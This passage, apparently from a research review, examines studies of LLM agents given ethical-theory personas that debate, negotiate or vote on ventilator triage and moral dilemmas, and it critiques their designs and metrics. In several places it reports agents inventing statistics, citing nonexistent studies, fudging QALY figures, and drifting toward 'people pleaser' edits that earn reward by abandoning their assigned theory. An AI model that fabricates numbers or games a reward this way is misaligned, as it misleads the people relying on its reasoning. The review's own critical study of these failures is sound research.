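| Consequentialist | Withdrawal | Lottery |
| Virtue ethicist | Lottery | No withdrawal |
| Catholic bioethicist | Lottery | |
| Care ethicist | Lottery | |
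| Kantian | | No withdrawal |
| Legal adviser | | Lottery |

Zohny writes in the abstract that the new membership changed the final positions of four continuing personas. Only three of the four changed their votes. The fourth, the disability-rights advocate, backed the lottery both times, for much the same reasons.

Each agent also voted only once per panel, so a "changed" vote is a difference between two separate runs and could have arisen without anyone persuading anyone. Zohny ran o3 at a temperature of 0.7, at which its answers vary from run to run even when the prompt is identical. As an invented example, if each continuing persona picked its favorite policy 70 percent of the time and one other policy 30 percent of the time, whoever else was on the panel, its two votes would differ 42 percent of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). At least three of the four personas would then differ in about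 one comparison in five. The real percentages are unknown without repeated runs.

In *Press Replay on Ethics*, a Uehiro Oxford Institute blog post, Zohny attributes the nurse's new vote to the legal adviser's warnings. That is plausible, since the legal adviser had argued that no English authority supports withdrawing a ventilator solely to give it to someone else. But the published excerpts from the nurse's explanation are about preserving the "therapeutic bond" with the patient and don't mention the law. The nurse's file also includes an instruction to seek consensus among the team, so if the nurse did follow the others, it was partly following instructions.

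The nurse said the lottery "guarantees" that staff would not have to remove a machine from a patient who was benefiting, but the lottery policy doesn't mention withdrawal. The virtue ethicist read the options more carefully and said that only the no-withdrawal policy offered that guarantee. Some of the agreement on the lottery may therefore rest on a ban on withdrawal that agents wrongly assumed it included.

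In the first panel, the virtue ethicist praised the lottery for combining "scientific rigour with neighbourly concern", and in the second it appealed to fidelity and trustworthiness. This change would be hard to call drift, because a person of good character could defend either vote. But it brought the virtue ethicist to the Kantian's position, and the consequentialist gave up withdrawal, so the second panel ended closer to the Kantian on whether a hospital may take a machine away than the first panel's votes would have predicted.

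The Kantian agent rejected the lottery because the extra tickets denied people "equal respect". Zohny describes this as a rigid position that human participants might not have held so firmly. Another Kantian could defend an extra ticket for people from deprived areas, perhaps as a correction for unequal starting chances. Judging whether the agent was a caricature would require a benchmark for what Kantian theory implies about these policies, and nobody has set one.

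### The consequentialist's arithmetic

The consequentialist's new vote is the most interesting of the three because the agent gave numerical estimates. In the first panel, it estimated that withdrawal would produce "roughly 6–9 additional survivors" compared with policies that leave machines in place. When the nurse raised the distress of staff who would have to disconnect patients, the consequentialist replied that the benefit outweighed this harm by about six to one. It measured both in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year of life in full health.

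In the second panel, the consequentialist also counted the harm from lost public trust, lawsuits and staff leaving their jobs. It valued avoiding these at about 75 "eQALYs", presumably an adjusted version of the same unit. It weighed this against the loss of direct survivors under the lottery, which it put at less than 2 percent relative to the withdrawal policy.

One could defend this as sound consequentialist reasoning. The agent's persona file includes an instruction to weigh long-term and indirect effects, and a hospital that loses the public's trust may save fewer people. The legal adviser had also pointed out a risk, which the first panel had no lawyer to explain. A consequentialist who learns that a policy will probably lead to lawsuits should take them into account, and should oppose withdrawal if its side effects are bad enough.

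The other reading is that the agent came to oppose withdrawal for some other reason, such as a pull toward the majority, and then made up figures to justify its vote. The agent never explained how it quantified public trust, and Zohny writes that its reasoning appears "adaptively convenient". The blog post adds that personas sometimes cited studies that don't exist and fudged QALY numbers.

Comparing the two sets of figures helps somewhat. Let $n$ be the number of extra survivors under the withdrawal policy, $q$ the QALYs that each of them gains, and $C$ the total harm that withdrawal causes, also in QALYs. Withdrawal is better if

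$$nq > C.$$

Withdrawal comes out ahead if each extra survivor gains more than about 8 to 12.5 QALYs, given the second panel's harm of 75 and the first panel's 6 to 9 extra survivors. That is a close call for critically ill patients. The consequentialist on the first panel also said that giving up withdrawal would sacrifice about 80 QALYs, slightly more than 75. If the two units are comparable, the new harm alone would not clearly have changed that agent's vote.

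The estimate of lives saved also changed, from six extra survivors to less than 2 percent of the total. The scenario has 58 patients, and 2 percent of 58 is about 1.2, so the second consequentialist implied little more than one extra survivor at most. Each extra survivor would have to gain about 65 years of healthy life for withdrawal to come out ahead. Unless the second calculation covered a much longer emergency, with more than 300 survivors in all, the agent cut the main benefit of withdrawal by a factor of five or more while adding new costs. Lost trust and lawsuits don't directly explain why fewer people would survive.

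This makes it hard to believe that the figures produced the verdict, but it doesn't show that the agent wanted to join the majority. The first consequentialist's figures had no visible data behind them either, and they supported a minority position. That agent voted for withdrawal after reading the other members' objections to it, although the nurse agreed with it. One would expect an agent to invent figures when its file requires expected-value calculations and the scenario supplies almost no data, so the figures are little evidence of why it settled on a particular answer.

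### What would decide between the two readings

Zohny published the full transcripts, so the easiest check is to read the second consequentialist's opening statement. If that agent began by supporting withdrawal, something in the later discussion probably changed its position. If it already opposed withdrawal, chance is a more likely explanation, though earlier speakers could also have influenced it.

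The next step would be to run each panel perhaps 50 times and ask the consequentialist to vote on its own before every run. This would provide a baseline and show how often the vote varies by chance. If the consequentialist supported withdrawal in 40 of 50 solo votes but only 10 of 50 votes on the second panel, the panel would clearly be affecting its vote.

Another comparison is needed to separate the effect of information from the effect of group pressure. A researcher could add the legal adviser's claims to the scenario as background facts and question the consequentialist agent alone. If it dropped withdrawal as often as it did on the panel, the facts would be enough to explain the change. The researcher could then keep the facts fixed and have the other five agents argue for withdrawal. If the consequentialist's estimate of lost trust then fell from 75 QALYs to 10, it would be adjusting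 its figures to fit the majority's position.

It would also help to give the agents fixed values for the number of extra survivors, the years each one gains and the total harm. A faithful act utilitarian should then change its vote at the point where $nq = C$. An agent that kept voting for the lottery when withdrawal produced much more utility would be voting for some reason other than act utilitarianism.

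The more recent *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) studies policy debates that don't involve ethical theories, but it includes some of the controls that ADEPT lacks. Six agents, three on each side, speak once per round for three rounds. Before the debate and after each round, they answer a survey that never enters the conversation. In one control, each agent sees only its own past statements, which is the stricter control that the electric vehicle study lacked. In another, each agent answers the survey repeatedly without speaking.

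That study also gives a reason not to rely on transcripts. Two model judges rated how well GPT-6-sol agents justified their positions in discussions. The average was 1.94 out of 3 in groups where 47 percent of agents changed sides and 1.98 in groups where none did. Agents argued about as well in both cases, so the quality of the ADEPT speeches can't show whether the panel changed any agent's position.

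Zohny also raises the possibility that o3 itself leans toward options that look fair or uncontroversial. That could explain why the lottery won twice with different supporters, and it would resemble the pull toward a model's default that researchers have found in political debates. An easy test would be to ask o3 to choose a policy without any persona. The second panel's rejection of withdrawal does at least run against the shift toward utilitarian verdicts that *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) reports for groups of identical agents.

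### Everyday dilemmas with ordinary personas

Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, studied moral debates on a much larger scale, though none of their agents had to follow an ethical theory. They used 500 personas with four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each persona combined an age, gender, country, social class, political ideology and set of personality traits. They took 131 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are in the wrong, choosing relationship conflicts that had divided human readers. The agents rated who was to blame from 1 (strongly the post's author) to 5 (strongly the others).

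The researchers first recorded the answer each agent gave on its own, then paired agents whose answers conflicted. The two agents argued for up to five turns and gave a new rating after each turn. If their ratings became similar, the debate stopped.

The personas' politics and personality had the clearest effects on whether agents agreed. Libertarian personas reached agreement most often. Authoritarian personas, on both the left and the right, agreed less often and took longer. Personas high in openness or agreeableness also agreed more often. When a debate ended in agreement, personas low in these traits were more likely to have kept their original answer.

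Something similar could happen by accident in a debate between ethical theories. If a researcher makes the Kantian agent blunt and the care ethicist agent warm, the care ethicist may concede more because of its personality, and a reader might attribute the concessions to Kant's arguments. Giving both agents the same personality would remove this problem.

Liu and colleagues measured confidence by the probability that the model assigned to the rating it chose. Confidence rose during the debates in every persona group, whether or not agents changed their ratings. An agent that moved from blaming the author to blaming the others could be surer of its new answer than it had been of the old one, so rising confidence does not show entrenchment.

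The rise may come from the agents' own writing rather than from their opponents' replies. Once an agent has written a paragraph blaming the author, a rating that also blames the author will become more probable. A control in which agents write but read no replies would separate the effect of writing from the effect of the opponent.

A model judge also scored each turn for appeals to emotion, authority and logic. All three generally declined over the debates, with emotional appeals falling most and logical ones least. If the agents had escalated into slogans, one would expect the opposite. Liu and colleagues describe the result both as more tempered argumentation and as a move to weaker persuasive strategies.

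The prompt could also explain why many final turns score low. It asked agents that agreed with their opponents to explain why, which requires little persuasion. Looking only at debates that never reached agreement would show whether scores also fall when agents still disagree.

These debates come closer than ADEPT's to testing mutual polarization because they include solo answers and a rating at every turn. But the main measures of persuasion are how often agents agreed, how quickly they did so, and which agent kept its original answer. Two agents that began at 2 and 4 and finished at 1 and 5 would count as failing to agree, just like two agents that never moved. Reanalyzing the ratings from each turn could separate these cases.

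The format of a question can also shift the ratings. When Liu and colleagues reversed the order of the two answers, Llama 4 Maverick's average rose from 2.71 to 3.05, or from slight blame for the author to neutral. GPT-4o's average moved less, from 2.72 to 2.59. Changing which persona spoke first did not significantly affect confidence or agreement.

In a separate test, the models gave ratings while imagining that they were one of the people in the conflict. GPT-4o's average rating was 3.30 as the author and 1.82 as the author's opponent, so in each role it shifted blame onto the other person. Evidently, two copies of a model can disagree because they have different personal stakes, even without any difference in moral theory. ADEPT's panels combined theories with roles such as nurse and disability-rights advocate, which makes it harder to tell what the theories contributed.

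### The missing direct test

No published study appears to have directly tested whether agents with ethical personas polarize each other. Such a test would assign two agents rival theories, score their stances over many rounds, and compare the results with solo answers and a no-discussion control. Several projects include some of these steps.

The closest example is a teaching tool described in *Heterogeneous Debate Engine* (Masłowski and Chudziak, 2026). Agents playing Kant and the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas debated the trolley problem against agents playing the early utilitarians John Stuart Mill and Jeremy Bentham. In the problem, a person can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. All the agents ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each debate had ten turns, and in the fourth a moderator introduced a complication, such as making the five people convicted murderers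 and the one a scientist who could cure cancer.

Masłowski and Chudziak tested four versions of the system in two debates each. In the simplest version, the agents could look up philosophical texts. The other three added a structured list of each philosopher's beliefs, a list of weaknesses in the opposing theory, or both. The belief lists included prohibitions, such as one against reducing morality to calculation.

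The main outcome was "doctrinal accuracy", the share of turns where an agent used at least two keywords from its theory, such as "duty" and "categorical imperative" for Kant. It rose from 0.51 in the simplest version to 0.90 with the belief lists and 1.00 with both additions.

An agent could get a perfect score on this measure with a caricature of Kant, simply by filling every turn with his vocabulary. The measure doesn't record the agents' verdicts, so it can't show whether they moved closer together or further apart. The four agents shared ten turns, so each spoke only two or three times.

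Adding only the list of the opponent's weaknesses raised doctrinal accuracy from 0.51 to 0.79, even though the list contained nothing new about an agent's own theory. Masłowski and Chudziak think that agents had to spell out their own theory to attack the other one. If so, preparing to face a rival makes agents sound more like textbook members of their school. This could be the beginning of exaggeration, or an improvement over the generic moral advice they had been giving. There were only two debates per version, which is too few to tell which explanation is right or to rule out chance.

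Other debates paired agents from related traditions, with Aristotle and Plato on one side and Aquinas and Augustine on the other. These agents often drifted into arguing about faith and reason. After the moderator's complication, only 6 percent of turns contained enough relevant keywords, compared with 100 percent when Aristotle and Aquinas faced Mill and Bentham. Agents that share an ethical theory may find something else to argue about instead of simply agreeing, as one of the paired Republican agents did when it took the other side.

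*Dinner party conversations with an LLM* (Nguyen, 2026) paired a utilitarian agent with a deontological one and had them talk with eight human participants about topics such as legalizing drugs. Each agent chose a position at the start and had instructions not to change it. The utilitarian was also a risk-tolerant technology executive and the deontologist a human-rights lawyer, so the two would probably have disagreed even without their theories. The study tested whether people found the conversation less flattering than one with an ordinary chatbot, and its design can't show whether the agents would have polarized.

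Other projects have studied ethical theories and debate without assigning the theories to the debaters. Giovannelli and Kent (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains*, gave debaters rival theories of knowledge, such as empiricism and rationalism, and assigned an ethical theory only to the adjudicator. They found that the adjudicator's values determined the overall direction of the debates. In a debate between a Kantian and a utilitarian, a judge's own theory could likewise decide which of them gives way. Huang, Pi and Mougan (2024), in *Moral Persuasion in Large Language Models*, had one agent try to change another's moral decisions, but tested prompts based on ethical theories in a separate experiment.

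Mayoral-Macau, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *KITA AI*, describe a policy tool that is closer in purpose. Its agents have both a social background and an ethical framework, and the tool reports lasting disagreement as a result. Agents must quote the argument they object to, and an agent that doesn't answer an objection concedes it. This makes it easy to trace who conceded what, but an agent can concede a point without changing its view of the policy, so a researcher would still have to ask for its stance separately. The paper gives no data on how far the agents' stances moved.

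## Negotiations over scarce resources and conflicting values

Negotiation can push agents' opening offers further apart without changing their views. Suppose a utilitarian agent and a Kantian agent have to write one ventilator policy, and each expects to settle halfway between their opening offers. On a scale from −1 (withdrawing a ventilator is never permissible) to +1 (it is always permissible), the utilitarian's own answer is +0.5 and the Kantian's is −0.5. If both open with their own answers, they settle at 0. If the utilitarian opens at +0.9 instead, they settle at +0.2, which is closer to its own answer. The Kantian can bring the settlement back to 0 by opening at −0.9. The gap between their offers has then grown from 1.0 to 1.8, although their own answers haven't changed.

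Negotiators also trade concessions, and they may accept a policy they still consider wrong if deadlock would be worse for them. Researchers can therefore overestimate the disagreement between two agents if they judge by opening offers, and underestimate it if they judge by final deals. They could ask each agent for the worst deal it would accept as well as its stance.

### Dividing a hospital's resources

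The experiment closest to the ventilator case is the hospital triage study in *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (Chaki, Gourru and Velcin, 2026), in which two agents divided a hospital's resources among eight patients. In the standard version, the hospital had three intensive care beds, two ventilators, three surgery slots, 80 hours of nursing a week and limited stocks of two medicines. The agents saw each patient's condition, needs, age, gender, race, social class and approximate chance of survival. They took turns proposing an allocation and criticizing the other's proposal. After three rounds, each submitted a final allocation. The agents ran on Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5.

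Only one agent in each pair had an ethical theory. A program searched philosophical texts and added the five most relevant passages to that agent's prompt. The passages came from Mill for the utilitarian, Rawls for the Rawlsian (who puts the worst-off person first) and Dworkin for the egalitarian. Other pairs included a care ethicist, a libertarian or a prioritarian, who gives extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off.

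The opponent was either an agent with no assigned theory or a biased agent instructed to favor patients who were white, young, male or rich. Combining 50 groups of patients, six theories and two kinds of opponent gave 600 debates.

No agent in Chaki and colleagues' study faced an opponent with a rival ethical theory, so the study can't show what happens when a utilitarian bargains with a Rawlsian. It can't show how a utilitarian bargains with a Kantian either, since Kantian ethics wasn't among the six theories used. In one published debate, the agent with no theory even used a utilitarian argument against the utilitarian, saying that treating a 90-year-old with a poor prognosis might not maximize total welfare. Chaki and colleagues also describe no penalty for failing to agree, so the setup lacks part of what makes a negotiation.

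### What the scores measure

All the measures are based on $c_i$, the share of patient $i$'s needs that an allocation meets. A patient with respiratory failure might need an intensive care bed, a ventilator, a medicine and nursing. If the patient gets everything except the ventilator, $c_i$ is 3/4.

The utilitarian measure is expected survival gain, where $p_i$ is the patient's chance of survival with adequate treatment:

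$$\text{ESG} = \sum_{i=1}^{8} p_i c_i$$

The Rawlsian measure is the score of the worst-off patient, $\min_i c_i$.

The egalitarian measure is the Gini coefficient of nursing hours. With the eight patients' hours sorted from smallest to largest as $h_{(1)}, \dots, h_{(8)}$, it is

$$G = \frac{2\sum_{i=1}^{8} i\,h_{(i)}}{8\sum_{i=1}^{8} h_{(i)}} - \frac{9}{8}$$

It equals 0 if everyone gets the same number of hours and 0.875 if one patient gets them all.

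The table shows how the agents with theories scored against the opponent without one.

| Assigned theory | Expected survival gain (higher is better) | Worst-off patient's score (higher is better) | Inequality in nursing hours (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 5.17 | 0.504 | 0.268 |
| Rawlsian | 4.94 | 0.668 | 0.302 |
| Egalitarian | 5.11 | 0.673 | 0.264 |
| Prioritarian | 5.54 | 0.743 | 0.227 |
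| Care ethics | 5.40 | 0.703 | 0.131 |

None of the agents assigned these three theories did best on its own theory's measure. The utilitarian came third on expected survival gain, behind the prioritarian and the care ethicist. The Rawlsian came fourth on the worst-off patient's score, and its nursing hours were the least equal.

Chaki and colleagues attribute this to the models' own biases. They think the models lean toward prioritarianism, which would fit other evidence that language models lean left politically. That may be right, but some of the measures are such a poor fit for the theories they are meant to represent that a low score is weak evidence that an agent failed to follow its assigned theory.

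The biggest problem is that any amount of a resource counts as meeting the need for it. One unit of medicine earns as much as fifteen, so an agent can raise its score by giving every patient a little of everything. A utilitarian agent that gave a promising patient a full course of treatment would get no credit for the extra doses. Spreading resources thinly improves both the survival and worst-off scores, which might be why the prioritarian did best on both.

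The utilitarian measure also weights each patient's needs by their chance of survival rather than by the difference that treatment makes. In the published debate, the hospital had only two surgery slots. The utilitarian agent first gave one to a 62-year-old waiting for a joint replacement, who had an 89 percent chance of survival. Its opponent gave that slot to a 40-year-old with multiple fractures and a 13 percent chance, and the utilitarian agent accepted the change. This lowered its expected survival gain. But someone waiting for a joint replacement will probably survive without it, so the concession may have been good utilitarian reasoning that the measure recorded as a failure.

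The Rawlsian measure has a similar flaw. In the study's example patients, someone with acute trauma needs an intensive care bed, a ventilator and nursing, and someone waiting for elective surgery needs the surgery, a medicine and nursing. If the first patient gets no ventilator and the second gets no surgery, both score 2/3, so the measure treats them as equally badly off. The egalitarian measure ignores everything except nursing, and an agent can score better on it by giving a patient who needs little nursing as many hours as one who needs a lot.

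The measure for the libertarian agent was how much $c_i$ varied between patients, with less variation counting as better. A libertarian who follows Nozick cares whether people are entitled to what they hold and has no particular reason to want equal shares. An appendix describes the same measure as egalitarian, and the results table omits the libertarian agent.

The figures for expected survival gain are also puzzling. According to the main text, survival chances were spread evenly between 0 and 1, so eight of them would add up to about 4 on average. No allocation can score above that total, yet the prioritarian averaged 5.54. An appendix mentions separate ranges for different types of patient, which may have raised the total. The significance tests compare each agent only with its own opponent, so they don't show whether the difference between 5.17 and 5.54 could be due to chance.

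The agent may not have received its theory in a useful form either. In the published utilitarian debate, the search terms for the third round included "relational care", from care ethics, and "maximin", from Rawls's theory. The search could easily have missed the passages most helpful to a utilitarian.

### Did the opponents push each other away?

The triage study contains one hint of polarization, in how the opponents scored. The table below shows the worst-off patient's score for both agents in each pairing.

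| Assigned theory | Agent with theory | Opponent without theory | Agent with theory, facing bias | Biased opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.504 | 0.418 | 0.462 | 0.233 |
| Rawlsian | 0.668 | 0.371 | 0.593 | 0.061 |
| Egalitarian | 0.673 | 0.573 | 0.615 | 0.283 |
| Prioritarian | 0.743 | 0.658 | 0.711 | 0.503 |
| Care ethics | 0.703 | 0.525 | 0.615 | 0.185 |

The biased agent always had the same instructions, so the large differences in its scores probably come from its opponents. It treated the worst-off patient worst when it faced the Rawlsian, the agent with the strongest duty to protect that patient. The opponent without a theory did the same. Perhaps the Rawlsian's demands provoked resistance, but it's also possible that every agent pulled its opponent toward helping the worst-off patient and the Rawlsian was the least persuasive.

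The biased agent's solo baseline would help decide between these explanations. If the agent scored 0.02 alone, the Rawlsian improved its allocation slightly, but if it scored 0.30, the Rawlsian drove the agent away. The results table gives only final allocations, so both explanations remain possible.

The Rawlsian's own score fell from 0.668 against the opponent without a theory to 0.593 against the biased one. Chaki and colleagues interpret this as a compromise the Rawlsian made while trying to correct its opponent's unfairness. But the other four agents also scored lower against the biased opponent, by 0.03 to 0.09, and the care ethicist's score fell most. The drop therefore seems more likely to be a general effect of arguing with a biased agent than anything specific to Rawls. The two scores also come from separate sets of debates, so they don't show the Rawlsian changing its position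 over the rounds.

Chaki and colleagues also argue that negotiation can make the outcome fairer than either agent's first proposal. In the debate they publish in full, which they present as a negative example, negotiation made the outcome less fair. Between the first round and the last, the worst-off patient's score in the utilitarian agent's allocation fell from 0.50 to 0.25, and inequality in nursing hours rose from 0.19 to 0.22. The 90-year-old patient lost half of their nursing hours and all of one medicine.

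The two agents in that debate agreed on beds, the ventilator and surgery by the second round, but they had more trouble with one of the medicines. The hospital had 45 units, and the agents' final plans used 50 and 53. It is easier to satisfy everyone when a plan can exceed the supply, and a researcher who checked only whether the two plans were similar would have missed that both did.

The study attributes the remaining disagreement to Arrow's impossibility theorem. Roughly, the theorem shows that no rule for combining individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking can meet a few reasonable conditions for every possible set of rankings. This doesn't imply that two particular agents must fail to find a fair plan, so it can't explain why these two did.

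### Rewarding agreement

Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2026) penalized deadlock in *Learning to Negotiate*. They had two copies of the model Qwen3-14B negotiate over 1,100 invented dilemmas and trained the model on the results. In one dilemma, a hospital has one ventilator left and must choose between a young parent and an elderly scientist whose research could save thousands.

The agents took roles from 25 pairs of opposed personas. Most pairs contrasted working styles, such as finishing quickly versus taking as long as perfection requires. One persona had to base its plan on a philosophy "like Stoicism or Utilitarianism", but its opponent had to be funny and playful, so even this pair didn't oppose two ethical theories.

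Each negotiation lasted at most seven turns. After each turn, a separate model judged whether both agents had accepted the same concrete plan. If they had, one agent wrote up the plan, and a model judge scored it from 0 to 5 for "collective agency", which roughly means how well the plan increases people's understanding, power to act and capacity to grow, while helping others do the same. If the agents hadn't agreed by the end, the reward was 0.

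The training compared eight negotiations over the same dilemma. Each negotiation's reward $r_i$ became an advantage:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Suppose seven negotiations earn a 4 and one ends in deadlock and earns a 0. The mean is 3.5 and the standard deviation is about 1.32, so each agreement gets an advantage of +0.38 and the deadlock gets −2.65. The model becomes somewhat more likely to talk as it did in the successful negotiations, and much less likely to talk as it did in the failed one. A Kantian agent that caused the deadlock by refusing to deceive a patient would get the same 0 as one that was merely stubborn.

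On dilemmas the model hadn't trained on, the agreement rate rose from about 91 to 97 percent after training, and the average number of rounds fell from 2.3 to 1.9. The penalty can't explain most of the agreement, because the agents already agreed nine times out of ten before training. A better explanation is the prompt, which instructed each agent to account for the other's objective as well as its own. Anantaprayoon and colleagues didn't train a version without the penalty, so it isn't clear how much of the six-point rise the penalty caused.

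Even the two personas that were hardest to reconcile, one wanting a perfectly orderly plan and the other a plan with some chaos in it, agreed 82.5 percent of the time.

High agreement would be a good result if the plans preserved what each persona cared about, but the training never rewarded that directly. Anantaprayoon and colleagues acknowledge that faster agreement could mean premature compromise, and in one of their comparisons, speed alone was a poor guide to quality. A version of the model trained for collective agency without negotiation reached agreement in about 1.7 rounds, compared with 2.1 for the original model, but a model judge preferred its resolutions only about 40 percent of the time. The version trained through negotiation also agreed faster than the original, and the judge preferred its resolutions 57 to 63 percent of the time.

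*Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) includes a more useful standard in its prompt for generating compromises. A compromise must keep at least one core moral aim from each side and give an explicit rule for the trade-off, such as a threshold or an if/then condition, rather than vague talk of balancing both sides.

One negotiation published in *Learning to Negotiate* seems to fail this test. A therapist's client has confessed to a serious crime that someone else is in prison for. One agent's persona calls for honoring patient confidentiality, and the other's calls for pursuing justice for the innocent person. The trained agents agree that the therapist should encourage the client to come forward voluntarily, which, according to the final write-up, "ensures" the prisoner's exoneration.

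The plan does not ensure this, because the client can refuse. A refusal would fully satisfy the confidentiality agent's position and do nothing for the justice agent's. The plan would be a real compromise if it specified what the therapist would do after a refusal, such as contacting the prisoner's lawyer after a set date. The agents reached agreement by leaving out this step, which is exactly where the two values conflict.

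A utilitarian agent and a Kantian agent could avoid the ventilator question by agreeing that the hospital should "respect every patient while saving as many as possible". To find out whether they had resolved anything, a researcher could ask each agent separately what the policy requires when only one ventilator is left. If one says to move it and the other says to leave it, they have agreed only on the wording. If they give the same answer, the researcher could compare it with each theory's benchmark to see whether one agent had given up its theory.

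### Roles that override payoffs, and anger that doesn't end talks

An agent without special training would learn the consequences of deadlock only from its prompt, and it might ignore them. In *When Identity Overrides Incentives*, Manoranjan and Gaikwad (2026) tested how agents respond to stated payoffs. Their four agents were an industrialist, a government, an environmental activist and a citizen. Each made one choice, such as whether to pollute or produce cleanly, without talking to the others. The agents were not assigned ethical theories and did not bargain, and the four models tested were fairly small.

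The researchers checked whether the four choices formed a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent could have earned more by changing only its own choice. In 12 of the 53 scenarios, the equilibrium was a "tragedy" in which everyone made the environmentally harmful choice. Agents with personas almost never reached it, even when given the full table of payoffs. With the payoffs but no personas, the smaller Qwen model reached it in 65 percent of runs and the larger one in 90 percent. The Llama and Mistral models did not reach it under any condition.

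A tragedy occurs only if all four agents make the harmful choice, so an activist that always campaigns can prevent one alone, whatever the industrialist does. Avoiding a tragedy therefore doesn't show that every persona overrode its payoffs.

The agents without personas didn't reliably follow the payoffs either. In the 41 scenarios with an environmentally friendly equilibrium, the larger Qwen model reached an equilibrium 96.1 percent of the time with no persona and no payoff table. Adding the table reduced this to 16.6 percent. A model that was following the payoffs should have done well in both kinds of scenario. Perhaps the table, which listed four payoffs for each of 16 outcomes, mostly prompted the model to act selfishly.

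Still, the persona made a large difference while the payoffs stayed the same. With ethical personas, the same behavior could be a sign that an agent is faithful to its role. A Kantian agent that refuses to trade a patient's rights for points is faithful, while a utilitarian agent that ignores the harm of having no policy is not. It would help to describe the harm of deadlock in terms that matter under both theories, such as patients dying while the hospital has no policy, rather than as lost points.

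Angry language is another possible sign of polarization, but it doesn't predict deadlock very well. In *Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue*, Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) simulated a dispute between a buyer and a seller over a basketball jersey meant for the buyer's terminally ill nephew. The two had already insulted each other in public reviews, and they bargained over a refund, the reviews and apologies until one accepted an offer or walked away. Kwon and colleagues ran 250 dialogues with each of four models and compared them with 248 dialogues between people.

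| Negotiators | Share that ended in a walkout | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|
| People | 13% | 5.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0% | 7.3 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 18% | 8.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 22% | 6.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 53% | 11.6 |

All four models sounded angrier than people, according to a program that rated the anger in each message. Claude sounded by far the angriest, averaging about 0.65 compared with 0.29 for people, but its negotiations never ended in a walkout. In one Claude dialogue, the first two messages scored 0.93 and 0.98 for anger. Ten messages later, the buyer gave up the refund in exchange for an apology and the removal of the seller's review, and the anger score had fallen to 0.10.

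Kwon and colleagues noticed that the models' bargaining sometimes didn't match the priorities in their instructions, so the early anger may not always be a tactic for getting a better deal. An agent that bargains hardest for a low-priority item might be exaggerating as a tactic, so that it can concede the item later, or it might have lost track of its priorities. To tell these apart, a researcher could check whether the agent gets something of higher priority in return when it concedes.

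The dispute also gave the two sides reasons to be angry, since the story included accusations of lying and fraud. A negotiation between two strangers over a ventilator would probably start more calmly.

### A parliament of moral theories

A moral parliament makes decisions through bargaining between ethical theories. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) develops the idea for people who aren't sure which theory is right. Someone who is 60 percent confident in utilitarianism and 40 percent in Kantian ethics imagines a parliament with 60 utilitarian delegates and 40 Kantian ones. The delegates can trade votes and propose new options before they vote.

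Newberry and Ord favor a voting rule under which each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. The rule protects minorities, who would otherwise lose every vote, and gives both sides a reason to compromise.

Suppose the utilitarian delegates value a policy of allowing ventilator withdrawal at 1 and a ban at 0, and the Kantian delegates do the reverse. If they all vote for their favorite, the expected value is 0.6 for the utilitarians and 0.4 for the Kantians. Someone then proposes allowing withdrawal only from patients who accepted that risk when they were admitted. If the utilitarians value this at 0.7 and the Kantians at 0.6, both groups do better if they all vote for it, because it is then certain to win.

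An extreme motion is a poor tactic here because only delegates who already agree with it will vote for it. But delegates can still exaggerate how much they dislike a compromise. If the Kantians claimed that the new policy was worth only 0.3 to them, less than the 0.4 they can expect without a deal, the utilitarians might offer them more. If both groups tried this, they could lose a deal that would have suited them both.

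Ouwerx, Forster and Ragoler designed an automated version with deontological, utilitarian and virtue-ethical delegates. Each delegate writes an answer to a moral question, and the others take turns editing it to fit their own theories. Every delegate then scores every answer from 0 to 1, and the answer with the highest weighted total wins:

$$S(A) = \sum_j w_j\, s_j(A)$$

Here $s_j(A)$ is the score that theory $j$'s delegate gives answer $A$, and $w_j$ is the weight of that theory. Training would reward each delegate for edits that fit its own theory and that the other delegates also score highly.

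A delegate could earn a lot under this scheme by abandoning its theory. Suppose the three theories have equal weight, and the deontological delegate can choose between two edits. The first scores 0.9 with each of the other delegates but only 0.3 with the deontological delegate's own scoring model, averaging 0.70. The second scores 0.6 and 0.7 with the other delegates and 0.7 with its own model, averaging 0.67. The first edit would win, even though the delegate has nearly given up on deontology. Ouwerx and colleagues call such a delegate a "people pleaser". To discourage this, the scheme would give a delegate the full bonus for a winning edit only if the edit scored above a threshold on the delegate's own theory. With a threshold of 0.5, the first edit would earn little or no bonus.

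This design addresses both ways a negotiation can go wrong, since delegates lose if they are too extreme for anyone else to accept or if they agree to everything. Ouwerx and colleagues tested only the scoring, so whether the design would work is unknown. They showed 40 answers to moral questions, with a human-chosen score for each theory, to Claude, Bard and ChatGPT, then had the models score 20 more. The total squared error was 2.98 to 3.78, compared with 4.60 to 12.23 for models that gave one score for all three theories. The comparison favored separate scores, because a single score can't match three different targets.

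The human-chosen scores raise a bigger concern. One of the 20 test answers states that taking prisoners' organs by force is wrong, even to save lives. Its utilitarian score is 0, the lowest possible, as though a utilitarian would have to favor forced organ harvesting. Most utilitarians would oppose it, if only because of the fear and abuse it would cause. Delegates that learned from scores like this would caricature their theories even before the parliament met, and the threshold meant to keep them faithful would penalize a utilitarian delegate for taking a position that most utilitarians hold.

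## The effect of being seen by the other side or by an audience

A Kantian agent may answer the ventilator question differently if it expects the utilitarian agent to read the answer. For a language model, an audience is text in the prompt, such as a sentence about who will see the reply, so researchers can change the audience while keeping the case, the persona and the transcript the same.

An agent assigned an ethical theory would probably argue differently depending on whether its opponent, a judge or its own side is watching. It has a reason to placate an opponent that controls something it needs, and a reason to sound immovable if the two are bargaining. A judge gives it something to win, so it could overstate its case, or try to appear balanced if the judge seems to dislike dogmatism. A Kantian agent watched by other Kantians might refuse concessions that Kantian ethics allows, because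 each one could look disloyal.

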